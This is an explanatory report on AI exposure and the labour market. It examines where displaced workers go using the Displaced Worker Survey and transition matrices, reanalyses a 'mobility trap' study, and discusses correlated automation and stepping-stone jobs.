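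*AI and Coder Employment*, a Federal Reserve study by Crane and Soto (2026), found that the number of coders was still growing, but much more slowly than before ChatGPT. The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds* puts coders at about 3.7% of American workers. Crane and Soto found that slowdowns in the industries that employ coders did not explain the change, so something seems to have affected the occupation itself. AI is an obvious candidate, though companies in many industries may also have hired too many programmers during the pandemic.

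Cheaper programming could still create more programming jobs. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that better tools have historically lowered the price of software and led to so many new products that the number of developers grew. Jobs grow only if demand responds strongly enough to the lower price. Suppose AI halves both the labour in each piece of software and its price. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, sales rise to 2^1.5 = 2.83 times their old level, and employment rises by 41% (2.83/2 = 1.41). With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise to only 1.41 times their old level, and employment falls by 29%.

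More developers in total would not guarantee jobs for beginners, and the evidence on entry-level hiring is mixed. Meng and Chen cite a 2026 study in which firms that adopted Copilot, an AI coding assistant, tended to hire more entry-level software engineers. But the Burning Glass Institute (2026), which examined more than 500 skills across 52 tech job titles, warns of a widening gap between what employers expect and what entry-level workers can do. Coding may still suit a displaced worker who can combine it with knowledge of an industry, but it looks much riskier for someone who will finish a short course able to write only simple programs.

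### Weak effects: poor predictor or early days?

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that the effects of AI on workers in Denmark were smaller than 1%. One explanation for the small effects so far is that exposure scores don't predict much, since they leave out cost, law and customers' preferences. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) raises the concern that exposed work is also more sensitive to the wider economy, and the declines after 2001 and 2008 fit this.

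The other explanation is that employers have only begun to use AI. In Eckhardt and Goldschlag's study, about 9% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services, up from 5% a year and a half earlier. Roughly 95% of firms reported no net effect on employment. Dominski and Lee note that with earlier technologies, firms often rearranged tasks before they cut staff. Ahn and Carollo see signs of this in exposed workers, who have become more likely to change what they do within the same job.

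Any disappointing result can be explained by saying that it is still early, so that explanation needs a test. If it is right, effects should be larger where adoption is higher, and they should grow over time. The American evidence tends to support it. Job-finding fell most where exposure and adoption were both high, and the gap for young workers kept widening long after interest rates peaked. However, Ahn and Carollo report recent signs of recovery in job-finding among the same high-exposure, high-adoption workers.

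Official projections are also a reason for caution about exposed occupations. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects occupations with higher observed exposure to grow less through 2034, though they warn that past forecasts of such changes have a poor record.

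## What do surveys of displaced workers show about their next jobs?

The Displaced Worker Survey is the main American source on where people go after losing a job, which payroll counts by occupation don't show. The Census Bureau has added its questions to the Current Population Survey every two years since 1984. The survey records both the occupation a person lost and the one they have now, so it could in principle show how often displaced workers enter exposed occupations.

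### Who counts as displaced

Interviewers ask everyone aged 20 or over whether they lost or left a job in the past three calendar years, and why. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Technical Note*, workers count as displaced only if their workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or their position was abolished. The definition excludes the self-employed, so a freelance translator who lost every client to AI would not be counted.

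The headline figures are narrower still, covering only "long-tenured" workers, who had been with their employer for at least three years. If the former cashier lost her insurance job after a year, the figures would exclude that loss. Under the questionnaire, IPUMS's *January 2022 Displaced Worker, Employee Tenure, and Occupational Mobility Supplement*, people who lost several jobs answer only about the one they held longest. If she had also lost the supermarket job in the same three-year window, the survey would record her as an out-of-work cashier and omit both the course and the insurance job.

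Interviewers ask what kind of work the person did in the lost job and what their usual duties were, and coders use the answers to assign an occupation code. The code for the current job comes from the regular monthly interview. One person generally answers for the whole household, so some respondents describe a spouse's lost job.

### The August 2026 results

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that 3.3 million long-tenured workers lost jobs between 2023 and 2025, 746,000 more than in the previous survey period. Another 4.1 million people lost jobs they had held for less than three years. By January 2026, 66.1% of the long-tenured group were working again, 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% had left the labour force.

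Many of those who found work took a pay cut. About 1.6 million people who had lost a full-time job were working full time again. Of those who reported their old earnings, about 49% were earning at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the previous survey. If the people who didn't report earnings were similar, only about a quarter of all long-tenured displaced workers had lost a full-time job and found another that paid at least as much. The Bureau does not appear to adjust these figures for inflation. Fast wage growth in 2021–23 probably made it easier for workers in the previous survey to match their old pay, so the fall from 62% to 49% may overstate how much worse the new jobs are.

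Whether displaced workers found work depended little on the occupation they had lost. The 2024 figures in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Long-tenured displaced workers by occupation of lost job and employment status* (2024).

| Occupation of lost job | Working again, January 2024 | Working again, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and office | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| Natural resources, construction and maintenance | 54.8% | 67.4% |
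| Management and professional | 63.1% | 65.3% |
| Production, transportation and material moving | 73.7% | 65.3% |
| Service | 73.5% | 65.2% |

Some of these changes look large, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats them all as little change because the sample is small. According to its *Supporting Statement for Displaced Worker Supplement to the Current Population Survey*, interviewers reach about 40,000 of 132 million households, or one in 3,300. The estimate of 3.3 million long-tenured displaced workers is therefore based on about 1,000 people in the sample, and the 2024 rate for construction and related work is based on about 70.

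Office and sales workers, many of them in highly exposed occupations, had the highest reemployment rate in 2026, so exposure doesn't seem to have kept people out of work. But among people who had lost jobs in professional and related occupations, the share who were unemployed rose from 9.4% to 20.4%, a change the Bureau reports as a rise. Possible reasons include AI and weaker public-sector employment, since the share of displaced government workers with a new job also fell, to 57.8%.

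### Calculating destination exposure

The published tables show which occupation people lost and whether they now have a job, but not what the new job is. This gap is strange, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics says it collects data on the types of jobs people found partly to help develop training programmes. The tables also don't cover AI exposure or whether AI caused the job loss.

The individual answers, which the Census Bureau releases with names removed, would fill most of the gap. A researcher would need to:

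1. Select the displaced workers who have a job again, and look up the codes for their lost and current occupations. IPUMS, which distributes census and survey data, provides a version of the lost-job code that is comparable with its code for the current job.
2. Match these census codes to the codes that exposure scores use, averaging the scores where one census code covers several occupations.
3. For each origin occupation, average the scores of the jobs its former workers now hold, weighting each person by the number of people they represent.

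Suppose five displaced cashiers have equal weights, and cashiers have an AI exposure score of 0.30. Two find work as cashiers again, one goes into customer service (0.50), one stocks shelves (0.20) and one drives a van (0.10). Their average destination exposure is (0.30 + 0.30 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.10)/5 = 0.28. This is only 0.02 below their original score, even though one of the five moved to a much more exposed job. The share of people whose exposure rose is therefore worth reporting as well as the average.

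No published study seems to have done this calculation with AI exposure scores, and the small sample would make it difficult. The 2026 survey covers roughly 2,200 displaced people, including short-tenured workers, and about 1,500 of them had found work. That sample is large enough for a national average and perhaps for broad groups, but far too small for a transition matrix with about 500 origin and 500 destination occupations, which has 250,000 cells. Pooling older surveys would help, but most of those moves predate chatbots. Researchers have instead used the annual job moves in the main Current Population Survey, which are far more numerous but include voluntary ones.

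Errors in occupation codes would also bias the result. Coders classify the lost and current jobs separately, so someone who does the same work in both may appear to have changed occupation. Among people who appear to have left highly exposed occupations, these errors can make exposure seem to fall when it hasn't, just as errors in the exposure scores can.

### Changing occupation and losing pay

Several studies have used the two occupation codes to ask how different the new job is. Robinson (2018), in *Occupational Mobility, Occupation Distance, and Specific Human Capital*, measured the distance between occupations by the skills they require. The working-paper version, Robinson (2011), sets out the method in detail. Robinson took more than 50 ratings of each job from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, the predecessor of O\*NET, and reduced them to four factors: roughly, general intelligence,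 fine motor skills, strength and visual skills. If Δ₁ to Δ₄ are the differences between two occupations on these factors, the distance between them is

d = √[(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + Δ₃² + Δ₄²)/4]

A distance of 1 means that two jobs typically differ by one standard deviation on each factor. Robinson simulated assigning displaced workers to jobs at random to judge whether their real moves are long or short.

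Around 60% of displaced workers changed occupation, but they tended to move to work fairly close to their old jobs. Among men who changed occupation after a workplace closed between the early 1980s and early 2000s, 47% moved an occupational distance of less than 1, compared with 29% in the simulation. For women, the figures were 59% and 31%. About a third of the women's moves, and slightly fewer of the men's, were shorter than the average distance between two jobs that share an occupation code. Many of the recorded changes were therefore small, even before allowing for coding errors.

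Longer moves went with bigger pay losses and tended to be downward. Men who changed occupation after displacement went to jobs that required less general intelligence and more strength, while women's new jobs scored lower on all four factors. Among job changers in general, who include people who were promoted, the intelligence factor rose slightly. A displaced man who goes from an office to a warehouse has probably reduced his exposure to language models, but by Robinson's measure he has lost much of the value of his skills.

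In *Human capital specificity*, an earlier study of the same surveys, Poletaev and Robinson found that pay losses were more closely tied to a change in the mix of skills than to a change of industry or occupation as such. Displacement makes a change of industry more likely, according to Jackson's *Job Displacement and Sectoral Mobility*. But a cashier who moves into insurance may lose little pay if both jobs depend on handling customers. Better-paid workers seem to have an advantage, since Nawakitphaitoon and Ormiston (2015) found, in surveys from 2004 to 2010, that people who had earned more before displacement tended to find occupations more similar to their old ones.

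In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) measured how much the share of online job adverts asking for computer or software skills rose in each occupation between 2007 and 2017. They matched this measure to the occupation each displaced worker had lost. Workers from occupations where the share rose more had larger falls in earnings, and Braxton and Taska estimate that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss. The larger losses were concentrated among people who switched out of the most affected occupations.

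Braxton and Taska's explanation is that new technology raises the skill needed to get a job in the old occupation. Existing employees may keep working in the old way, but someone who loses a job has to meet the new standard or settle for lower-paid work elsewhere. The simple model in their *Online Appendix* (2022) shows when this lowers average pay. In an invented example, a drafting job pays $1,000 a week, an upgraded drafting job that needs new software pays $1,100, and the fallback pays $600. If 30% of displaced drafters cannot use the software, average pay after displacement is 0.3 × $600 + 0.7 × $1,100 = $950, a loss of 5%. If 20% cannot use it, average pay is unchanged, because the $100 gains of those who stay offset the $400 losses of those who leave.

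The appendix also shows that occupations with fast-rising software requirements neither shrank nor grew as a share of employment, and that average pay in them rose faster than elsewhere. An occupation can therefore have steady employment and rising pay while workers displaced from it fare badly. If AI has the same effect, the best course for some people may be one that teaches them the new skills they need to return to their old occupation. But software requirements from 2007 to 2017 are a different measure from AI exposure, and AI could lower the skill needed for some jobs instead of raising it.

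However, changes in occupation do not fully explain displaced workers' pay losses. Forsythe (2018) ranked occupations by median pay and found that displaced workers moved up and down the ranking in much the same way as other people who changed employer. If those moves had brought them the same pay changes as the other workers, their hourly pay would have risen by 5.5% on average, but it fell by 7%. This is compatible with Robinson's findings because Robinson's comparison group, unlike Forsythe's, includes promotions within a firm. Part of the loss probably comes from leaving a well-paying employer or losing skills that only that employer valued, and a course in a less exposed occupation cannot restore either.

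### Who says that AI took their job?

The Displaced Worker Survey does not include technology among its reasons for job loss. In the 2026 results, 44.4% of long-tenured displaced workers said their employer had abolished their position or shift. A worker replaced by a chatbot would probably choose that answer, but so would a manager whose job was cut in a merger.

Other surveys that asked workers directly about AI had very different results. CPA Practice Advisor's *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 workers laid off in the past two years, conducted by Resume Genius, a company that sells CV-writing tools. It found that 53% thought AI or automation had contributed to their layoff, but only 22% said their employer had confirmed it. The other 31% were guessing. Even an employer's confirmation isn't proof, since blaming AI may be less embarrassing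 than admitting to weak sales.

*How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* (Dixon, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers. Dixon, a sociologist and self-described AI pessimist, wrote in Fortune (2026) of being surprised by how few reported losing a job to AI since 2023. But the survey sampled only people with jobs, so it excluded anyone who had lost a job to AI and was still looking for another. In the government's survey, about a third of long-tenured displaced workers were not working.

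The most encouraging result comes from another 2026 survey, which covered 1,000 American workers who had lost a job in the past five years. Those who blamed AI were more likely to have found new work than those who lost jobs for other reasons, and they found it faster. They were also more likely to work in computer science, live in cities and know a lot about AI. Such people might find jobs quickly whatever the reason for their layoff, and they may be more likely than others to blame AI for it. If the layoffs blamed on AI were more recent, that could also explain some of the difference in speed, though not why more of these workers found jobs. Someone laid off six months ago who already has a new job cannot have taken more than six months to find it, while someone laid off four years ago could have taken much longer.

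Fox Business' *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* reports Gallup research in which 62% of laid-off workers had used AI once a year or less. People who rarely use AI may work in industries that were cutting staff anyway, so the finding doesn't show that learning to use AI protects a job.

Displaced workers often cannot know why they lost their jobs. They may be better able to say whether a colleague took over their tasks, software now does them, or nobody does. The official survey won't provide that information soon, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to use the same questionnaire again in 2028.

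## How exposed are the occupations that workers move into?

An exposure score covers one occupation at a time. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that this leaves out the other jobs open to its workers, which may also be exposed. Researchers can include those jobs by using a transition matrix, a table that shows the share of workers leaving each origin occupation who enter each destination. Combining the matrix with exposure scores gives destination exposure, the average AI exposure of the occupations that workers from a given origin enter.

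### Building a transition matrix

The first step is to count moves. If T(i, j) is the number of workers who left occupation i and entered occupation j, then

share entering j = T(i, j) / total number who left i

destination exposure of i = sum over all j of (share entering j × exposure of j)

Suppose 200 office clerks lose their jobs and all find new ones. The numbers are invented.

| New job | Workers | Share | AI exposure | Share × exposure |
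|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical work | 100 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Sales | 60 | 30% | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Warehouse work | 40 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| **Total** | **200** | **100%** | | **0.62** |

The clerks' average destination exposure is 0.62, but none of them has a job with that score. Four in five are in occupations that score 0.60 or more, and the rest are in warehouse jobs, which score 0.20.

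The result depends heavily on whether the researcher counts people who went back to the same kind of work. Without the 100 clerks who found clerical jobs again, 60% of the rest went into sales and 40% into warehouses, and destination exposure falls to 0.44. This figure covers only clerks who changed occupation, while the higher one covers all displaced clerks who found work. Most American studies use data on people who changed occupation, so they leave out a large group of workers whose exposure stayed the same. Around 40% of the displaced workers in Robinson's study had not changed occupation.

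A researcher can also use the matrix to look beyond the next job. Suppose the full matrix for these three kinds of work is as follows.

| Job lost | To clerical | To sales | To warehouse | Destination exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.62 |
| Sales | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0.54 |
| Warehouse | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.34 |

If all 200 former clerks also lost their new jobs, their average exposure after the second move would be 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.3 × 0.54 + 0.2 × 0.34 = 0.54. This assumes that former clerks who lose warehouse jobs move into the same mix of occupations as other warehouse workers, but someone with years of office experience may be more likely to return to an office.

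Later moves matter most for people early in their careers. *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (Gaur, 2026) uses online CVs to show that young American workers move quickly into better-paid and less routine occupations during their first ten years of work. A financial analyst, for example, may go on to a management job that depends more on judgement and dealing with people. An exposed first job can therefore lead to a less exposed second one. But in Gaur's model, automating the first job can lead to more automation in higher-level jobs. The former cashier is 41 and new to insurance, so she may not have time to advance through several jobs.

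Real matrices of moves between occupations need a lot of data. *Skill and spatial mismatches for sustainable development in Brazil* (2025) uses government records of formal employment contracts from 2011 to 2019, which cover about two-thirds of the country's labour force. Even so, the researchers merged some of their 570 occupations, leaving 409, partly so that actual moves connected every occupation to the others. American researchers usually rely on household surveys. The main study in this section has about 24,000 people who changed occupation and 454 possible destinations, so at least 88% of the cells in a 454-by-454 matrix would be empty. The researchers used three broad groups of occupations instead.

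### Safer than before, but still highly exposed

Suppose the average exposure of all workers in the economy is 0.40. The clerks' new exposure of 0.62 is well below their old exposure but well above that average, so they have moved to safer work and are still highly exposed. Which comparison to use depends on whether the question is how much the move reduced their exposure or how exposed they still are relative to other workers.

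| Benchmark | Invented value | The clerks' 0.62 is | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerks' old exposure | 0.80 | 0.18 lower | Has their exposure fallen? |
| Average for all workers | 0.40 | 0.22 higher | Are they more exposed than workers in general? |
| Average for current job openings | 0.50 | 0.12 higher | Do they enter more exposed work than the mix of openings would lead one to expect? |

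A drop in exposure from the old occupation to the new one is weaker evidence that retraining succeeded than it looks, because it depends partly on where the worker started. Clerks start near the top of the scale, so almost any change of occupation lowers their exposure, while almost any change raises a warehouse worker's. If both took jobs at random, their expected exposure would be 0.40, which is half the clerk's old exposure and twice the warehouse worker's.

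Combining the first two benchmarks may be more useful. The clerks' exposure used to be 0.40 above the average and is now 0.22 above it, so they have kept 55% of their extra exposure (0.22/0.40). A figure near 100% would mean that displaced workers mostly move to equally exposed jobs, and a figure near zero would mean that their old occupation makes little difference to how exposed their new one is.

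A clerk choosing a course needs to compare the jobs it is likely to lead to with the other jobs she could realistically get. None of these benchmarks helps her much, because her old job is gone and the average job is not one of her options. Researchers judging a training programme likewise need to know where similar clerks ended up without it.

### The "mobility trap" study

In *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, Song, Brand and colleagues (2026) studied where American workers go when they leave AI-exposed occupations. They concluded that workers in declining occupations are caught in a trap, and that those who leave are "5.2 times more likely" to enter another declining occupation than a growing one. The study covers all occupation changers, not just displaced workers, and classifies their new occupations by forecast employment rather than AI exposure, so this figure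 does not directly measure how exposed displaced workers' next occupations are.

Song and colleagues used an annual supplement to the Current Population Survey, covering 2018 to 2024. It asks people about their current job and the longest job they held in the previous calendar year. Of the 244,262 workers, 24,151 (about 10%) had changed occupation.

The sample includes only people whose old occupation scored above 0.5 on the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues. According to the supplement to *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, the scores count tasks that need extra software as fully exposed, which makes them gamma scores. The average across occupations is 0.499, so "high exposure" here means little more than above average. If those tasks were counted as half exposed, about half as many American workers would be above 0.5, judging by Mouchel and colleagues'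 count.

Song and colleagues used the Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year employment forecasts to decide which occupations are declining. In recent editions, an occupation counts as declining if the Bureau expects it to shrink by at least 1% over the decade. The average forecast is −9% for declining occupations and +11% for growing ones.

A fall of 9% in ten years is slightly less than 1% a year, which employers can often manage without layoffs. They also keep hiring to replace people who leave. In 2020, for example, the Bureau expected the number of computer programmers to fall by 18,300 over the decade, from 185,700, but it still predicted about 9,700 openings a year. So someone could train for a declining occupation, get a job in it and stay for years.

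Workers in declining occupations were about as likely to change occupation as other workers. Each year 10.1% of them did, the same share as in stable occupations, compared with 9.5% in growing ones.

### How 1.4 became 5.2

One of the study's charts shows the share of all moves that went from each of the three groups to each of the others. Dividing each share by the total for its origin group gives a transition matrix. The last column makes the same comparison as the column before it, but uses the study's statistical model, which adjusts for the size of occupations.

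| Occupation left | Entered growing | Entered stable | Entered declining | Declining ÷ growing | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 50% | 33% | 18% | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Stable | 29% | 47% | 23% | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| Declining | 28% | 34% | 38% | 1.4 | 5.2 |

(Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

Of the people who left a declining occupation, 62% moved into a growing or stable one, including 28% who moved into a growing one, and 38% moved into another declining one. The ratio of moves into declining occupations to moves into growing ones was about 1.4 to 1, far below 5.2. Among all movers, the share in declining occupations fell slightly, from 26.7% before the move to 25.3% after.

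In the model, people leaving declining occupations have odds of 2.44 of entering another declining occupation instead of a stable one, and odds of 0.47 of entering a growing occupation instead of a stable one. Dividing the first by the second gives the 5.2.

These odds differ from the raw shares mainly because the model adjusts for the number of people each occupation employs. Suppose a town has 2,000 jobs in growing occupations and 1,000 in declining ones, and 30 movers enter each group. The raw ratio is 1, but relative to the number of existing jobs, movers are twice as likely to enter a declining occupation (30/1,000 compared with 30/2,000).

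Judging by the averages in the study's supplement, growing occupations together employ about twice as many people as declining ones. Adjusting for that alone would raise the ratio from 1.4 to about 2.8. The rest of the gap probably arises because the model lets workers' destinations vary with age, education and other characteristics. If so, the published coefficients describe one reference group of workers, while the raw shares describe all workers. The result is harder to check because the supplement gives the size of the model's dataset as 2.0 million rows in the text and 10.5 million in the table.

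The size adjustment makes sense for testing whether workers have trouble getting into growing fields, given how many jobs those fields contain. But current employment is only a rough guide to vacancies. A large occupation may have few openings for newcomers if its members rarely leave or if it requires a licence. For measuring how often displaced workers end up in declining occupations, the raw shares are better than the adjusted ratio.

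Nearly three times as many people leaving growing occupations entered another growing occupation as entered a declining one, yet the adjusted measure makes them look 1.9 times as likely to enter a declining one. The adjusted ratio is 3.5 for people leaving stable occupations and 5.2 for people leaving declining ones. Much of the 5.2 therefore reflects something that applies to all movers, and that part can't be evidence that workers in declining occupations in particular are trapped.

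A note under another of the study's charts wrongly describes 2.44 and 0.47 as comparisons with people who left stable occupations. The supplement's coefficients for that comparison give 1.65 for entering a declining occupation and 1.09 for entering a growing one, in each case instead of a stable one. So people from declining occupations were, if anything, slightly more likely than people from stable ones to choose a growing occupation over a stable one. Dividing 1.65 by 1.09 gives about 1.5, which is a fairer measure of how much worse their moves were.

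In the raw shares, workers leaving declining occupations entered a declining occupation 38% of the time, compared with 23% for workers leaving stable occupations and 18% for those leaving growing ones. One possible reason is that declining occupations require similar skills.

### Pay after the move

The study's other headline finding is that nearly 70% of these workers moved sideways or down. Song and colleagues count a move as upward if median pay in the new occupation is at least 5% higher than in the old one. Because they compare occupations' pay rather than the workers' own, a clerk who takes a pay cut when entering a better-paid occupation counts as moving up.

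The 70% is a model's prediction of the share of moves from one declining occupation to another that were sideways or down. It applies only to non-Hispanic white workers aged about 35 to 56 whose education ended with high school, in 2024. For the same group, the study's coefficients imply that about 69% of moves between two growing occupations were also sideways or down, so a share near 70% is normal for these workers and has little to do with declining occupations.

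Overall, people who left declining occupations had about a 41% chance of moving up, compared with 34% for those leaving stable occupations and 31% for those leaving growing ones. This is partly because declining occupations pay less, about $50,000 a year on average compared with about $71,000 for growing ones, so people leaving them have more room to move up.

Moving up was more clearly linked to the occupation workers entered. Among people leaving declining occupations, the chance of moving up was 43% for those who entered a growing occupation and 30% for those who entered another declining one. This supports a modest version of the trap, in which many workers miss out on better-paid work in growing occupations. But the growing occupations may not have caused the difference, because workers who can get into them may have other advantages.

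### Why the study doesn't measure retraining into automated work

Song and colleagues' sample includes people who were promoted, changed career by choice or took a better offer. Displaced workers who are still looking for a job don't count as movers because they have no new occupation yet. Forced moves may well be worse than average, as they were in Robinson's study.

In *Exposure to Artificial Intelligence and Occupational Mobility*, Cazzaniga, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2024) found that 11.9% of British workers changed occupation code from one quarter to the next, but only 1.2% changed both occupation and employer. About 90% of the recorded changes were among people who stayed with the same employer. Some of these changes were probably promotions and others coding errors. The same-employer share may be lower in the American survey because it asks about jobs differently.

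A forecast decline is also different from exposure to AI, because the Bureau's forecasts account for population change, trade, demand for each industry's products and many kinds of technology. Song and colleagues found no simple relationship between exposure and forecast growth. Among highly exposed occupations, the Bureau expects strong growth for information security analysts and statisticians but steep falls for telephone operators and typists.

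The exposure cut-off applies only to the occupation a worker left. If a typist took a foundry job in an occupation that the Bureau expected to shrink, the study would count this as a move within declining work, even though the typist's exposure to language models had fallen sharply. If a typist became a statistician, the study would count this as a move to growing work, even though the new job was highly exposed. The 38% therefore doesn't measure the share of workers who moved from one AI-exposed occupation to another.

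The survey dates also make it hard to blame AI for where workers ended up. Song and colleagues used only the 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2024 surveys, because the Bureau's handbook came out every two years. Only the last took place after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The study also doesn't compare the occupations workers moved into with those from an earlier period, so it cannot show that AI made them worse.

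### Moves measured by AI exposure

Other studies have measured the AI exposure of both the old and the new occupation, though not for displaced workers. Eckhardt and Goldschlag followed workers in the most exposed fifth of American occupations for a year. These workers changed occupation more often than other workers did. But their chance of moving to a less exposed occupation began falling in 2019, before chatbots were widely used, and by 2025 was still well below its 2018 level. The pattern was similar on all five exposure measures they tried.

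Eckhardt and Goldschlag took this as a sign that workers weren't fleeing from AI. That is a reasonable reading, but workers who wanted to leave might also have found fewer openings elsewhere. Employed people with good salaries also have little reason to move to a warehouse job, while displaced workers have already lost the salaries that would have kept them from moving.

Their figure also covers moves in only one direction. Suppose a fifth of all workers are in the most exposed jobs, and in a year 5% of them move to less exposed jobs while 1.5% of everyone else moves the other way. The number of people in the most exposed jobs would rise slightly, because the second percentage applies to a group four times as large. Of every 1,000 workers, 10 would leave those jobs (5% of 200) and 12 would enter them (1.5% of 800).

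A move to equally exposed work may also be good for the worker, because AI is likely to complement people in some highly exposed occupations. Cazzaniga and colleagues divided occupations in Britain and Brazil into three groups, using Felten's exposure scores and a measure of how far AI is likely to complement the worker. This measure of complementarity depends on factors such as responsibility for other people's health, the need to meet people in person and the training a job requires. Judges are in the group with high exposure and high complementarity, because AI can search case law for them but society is unlikely to let it pass sentence. Paralegals are in the group with high exposure and low complementarity, and ballet dancers are in the group with low exposure.

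In surveys from before the pandemic, graduates in both countries often moved from jobs like a paralegal's to jobs like a judge's. Their pay usually rose, but their exposure stayed high. Workers without degrees were more likely to move to occupations with low exposure, which generally paid less. A study that measured only exposure would therefore find no improvement for the graduates and make the workers without degrees look more successful.

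These groups are based on judgements about which jobs people will want humans to do, and AI had hardly begun to affect those jobs when the workers moved. The results still suggest that education affects which of the two routes a displaced worker is likely to take, and a five-month office course seems unlikely to lead to the same jobs as a degree.

Researchers can put wage declines into the matrix instead of exposure scores. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) does this with a model of the American economy, and estimates that workers in occupations hit by AI recover about 25% of their relative wage losses by moving to other occupations, compared with 20% for earlier automation.

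Where workers go can also change what their new jobs pay. Koca (2025) points out that a worker who moves to the next-best occupation competes with the people already there. Suppose 10,000 clerks in a region lose their jobs and a fifth of them go to its warehouses, which employ 20,000 people. The 2,000 extra workers would equal 10% of the warehouse workforce, and pay there might fall even if AI never affected the work itself. The clerks' destination exposure would still be 0.62, because an exposure score doesn't measure how many people want the job.

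## Why might the easiest moves lead to similarly exposed work?

Workers who lose a job usually look for another that uses what they already know. A customer service representative at an insurer can look up policies and record claims, so she could become a claims clerk with little training. But if AI can do those tasks, it can do them in both jobs. Correlated automation is the tendency of two occupations to become automated together because they share tasks that the same technology can do.

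Suppose a share s of the work in the new job is familiar from the old one. Then

exposure of new job = s × exposure of familiar tasks + (1 − s) × exposure of unfamiliar tasks

A hypothetical clerk's familiar tasks have an exposure of 0.80, while the tasks she would have to learn average 0.30. A job in which 80% of the tasks are familiar has an exposure of 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.70. A job in which only 20% are familiar has an exposure of 0.40, but she would need much more training to get it.

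A weak point in the argument is that skills are not the same as tasks. Someone who has learned to calm angry callers can use the same skill to calm a confused patient in a care home, where a chatbot is much less useful. If mainly general skills like this one transfer, an easy move could still lead to much less exposed work.

### Maps of similar occupations

Researchers have mapped occupations to look for correlated automation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues linked two occupations more strongly if they shared more work activities, and gave rare activities more weight than common ones. So many jobs involve entering data on a computer that two occupations sharing this activity may have little else in common. As a simplified example, suppose each activity's weight is one divided by the number of occupations that involve it. An activity found in 10 occupations then has a weight of 0.1, and one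 found in 200 has a weight of 0.005, so sharing the rare activity counts as much as sharing 20 of the common ones.

On their map of American occupations, production, maintenance and construction jobs are at the bottom and healthcare and personal care are at the top. The most exposed groups (management, office support, and business and finance) are in the middle.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give two opposite interpretations. Exposed workers might find it easier to move because their jobs link to so many others. Alternatively, large job losses in the middle of the map could cut off routes that people elsewhere on it use to advance. The map doesn't show which interpretation is right, partly because it shows only the average for each broad group. But the three exposed groups are close to one another, so some of the shortest moves out of an office job probably lead to another exposed job.

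A map is only useful here if people tend to move between occupations that are close together on it, and they seem to. *The Iceberg Index* (2025) found that the pairs of occupations with the most similar skills largely matched the common moves in career records. *Skill-driven Recommendations for Job Transition Pathways* (2020) found that distances on a similar map of Australian occupations helped distinguish real job moves from randomly simulated ones. *The Structure of Occupational Mobility in France* (2024) found that moves mostly stay within blocks of related occupations, with only about one occupation in six in each block having significant moves to or from other blocks.

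The most direct test is a European study, *Mapping Career Causeways*. Kanders, Djumalieva and colleagues (2020) mapped 1,627 occupations for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, and coloured them by Suitability for Machine Learning, the 2018 measure. They called a move "desirable" if the new job suited the worker's skills and experience and paid about as much or more. About a third of the desirable moves from high-risk occupations led to another high-risk occupation. Among the desirable moves that were also the closest fit, about half did.

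Kanders and colleagues classed 217 occupations, or 13% of the total, as high-risk. If destinations were random, about 13% of moves would therefore lead to high-risk work. The actual shares were two and a half times and nearly four times as high.

Some of this clustering comes from the method. Kanders and colleagues took their risk scores from just over 900 American occupations, so many European occupations must share a score, and those that do are probably similar jobs. Shared scores would make neighbouring occupations look more alike in risk than they are. This seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the high-risk areas of the map cover much of clerical work and sales.

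Clerks had few desirable moves that would both lower their automation risk and give them more tasks that are hard to automate. The table shows the average number of such moves by occupational group, leaving out two groups with five or fewer high-risk occupations.

| Type of high-risk occupation | Number of occupations | Average number of safer moves |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 19 | 29.6 |
| Professionals | 72 | 19.8 |
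| Technicians and associate professionals | 48 | 19.5 |
| Service and sales workers | 21 | 13.2 |
| Clerical support workers | 50 | 8.0 |

Similar jobs can differ widely in how many safer moves they offer. Rail traffic controllers had none, taxi controllers had five and water traffic coordinators had ten, although all three share an occupation code in the international classification. Kanders and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to communication and planning skills.

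Clustering also limits how much lost pay workers can recover by changing occupation. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* estimates that clustering reduced this recovery by about 35% for earlier automation. Workers recovered 20% of their lost pay, but would have recovered about 31% without clustering (0.20/0.65 = 0.31). They recover somewhat more when AI causes the loss, because AI mainly affects mental work and mental skills are useful in more occupations. Clustering may therefore be a smaller problem with AI than it was with robots, at least if AI continues to affect some kinds of mental work much more than others.

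### Stepping-stone jobs

The former cashier's move into customer service is a common way for people without a degree to get ahead in the United States. Muro and colleagues (2026) studied such moves in *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs*, for Brookings and Opportunity@Work, a non-profit that promotes hiring people for their skills. They focused on "Gateway" occupations, which lead from low-paid entry-level jobs to better-paid ones. For example, cashiers and receptionists often become customer service representatives, and some of those later become human resources assistants or sales representatives.

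The researchers identified the stepping stones by combining wages and skill similarity with ten years of survey data on job moves. The data represent about 130 million moves, according to *Written Testimony of Justin Heck, Opportunity@Work* (Heck, 2026), given to a Senate subcommittee in July.

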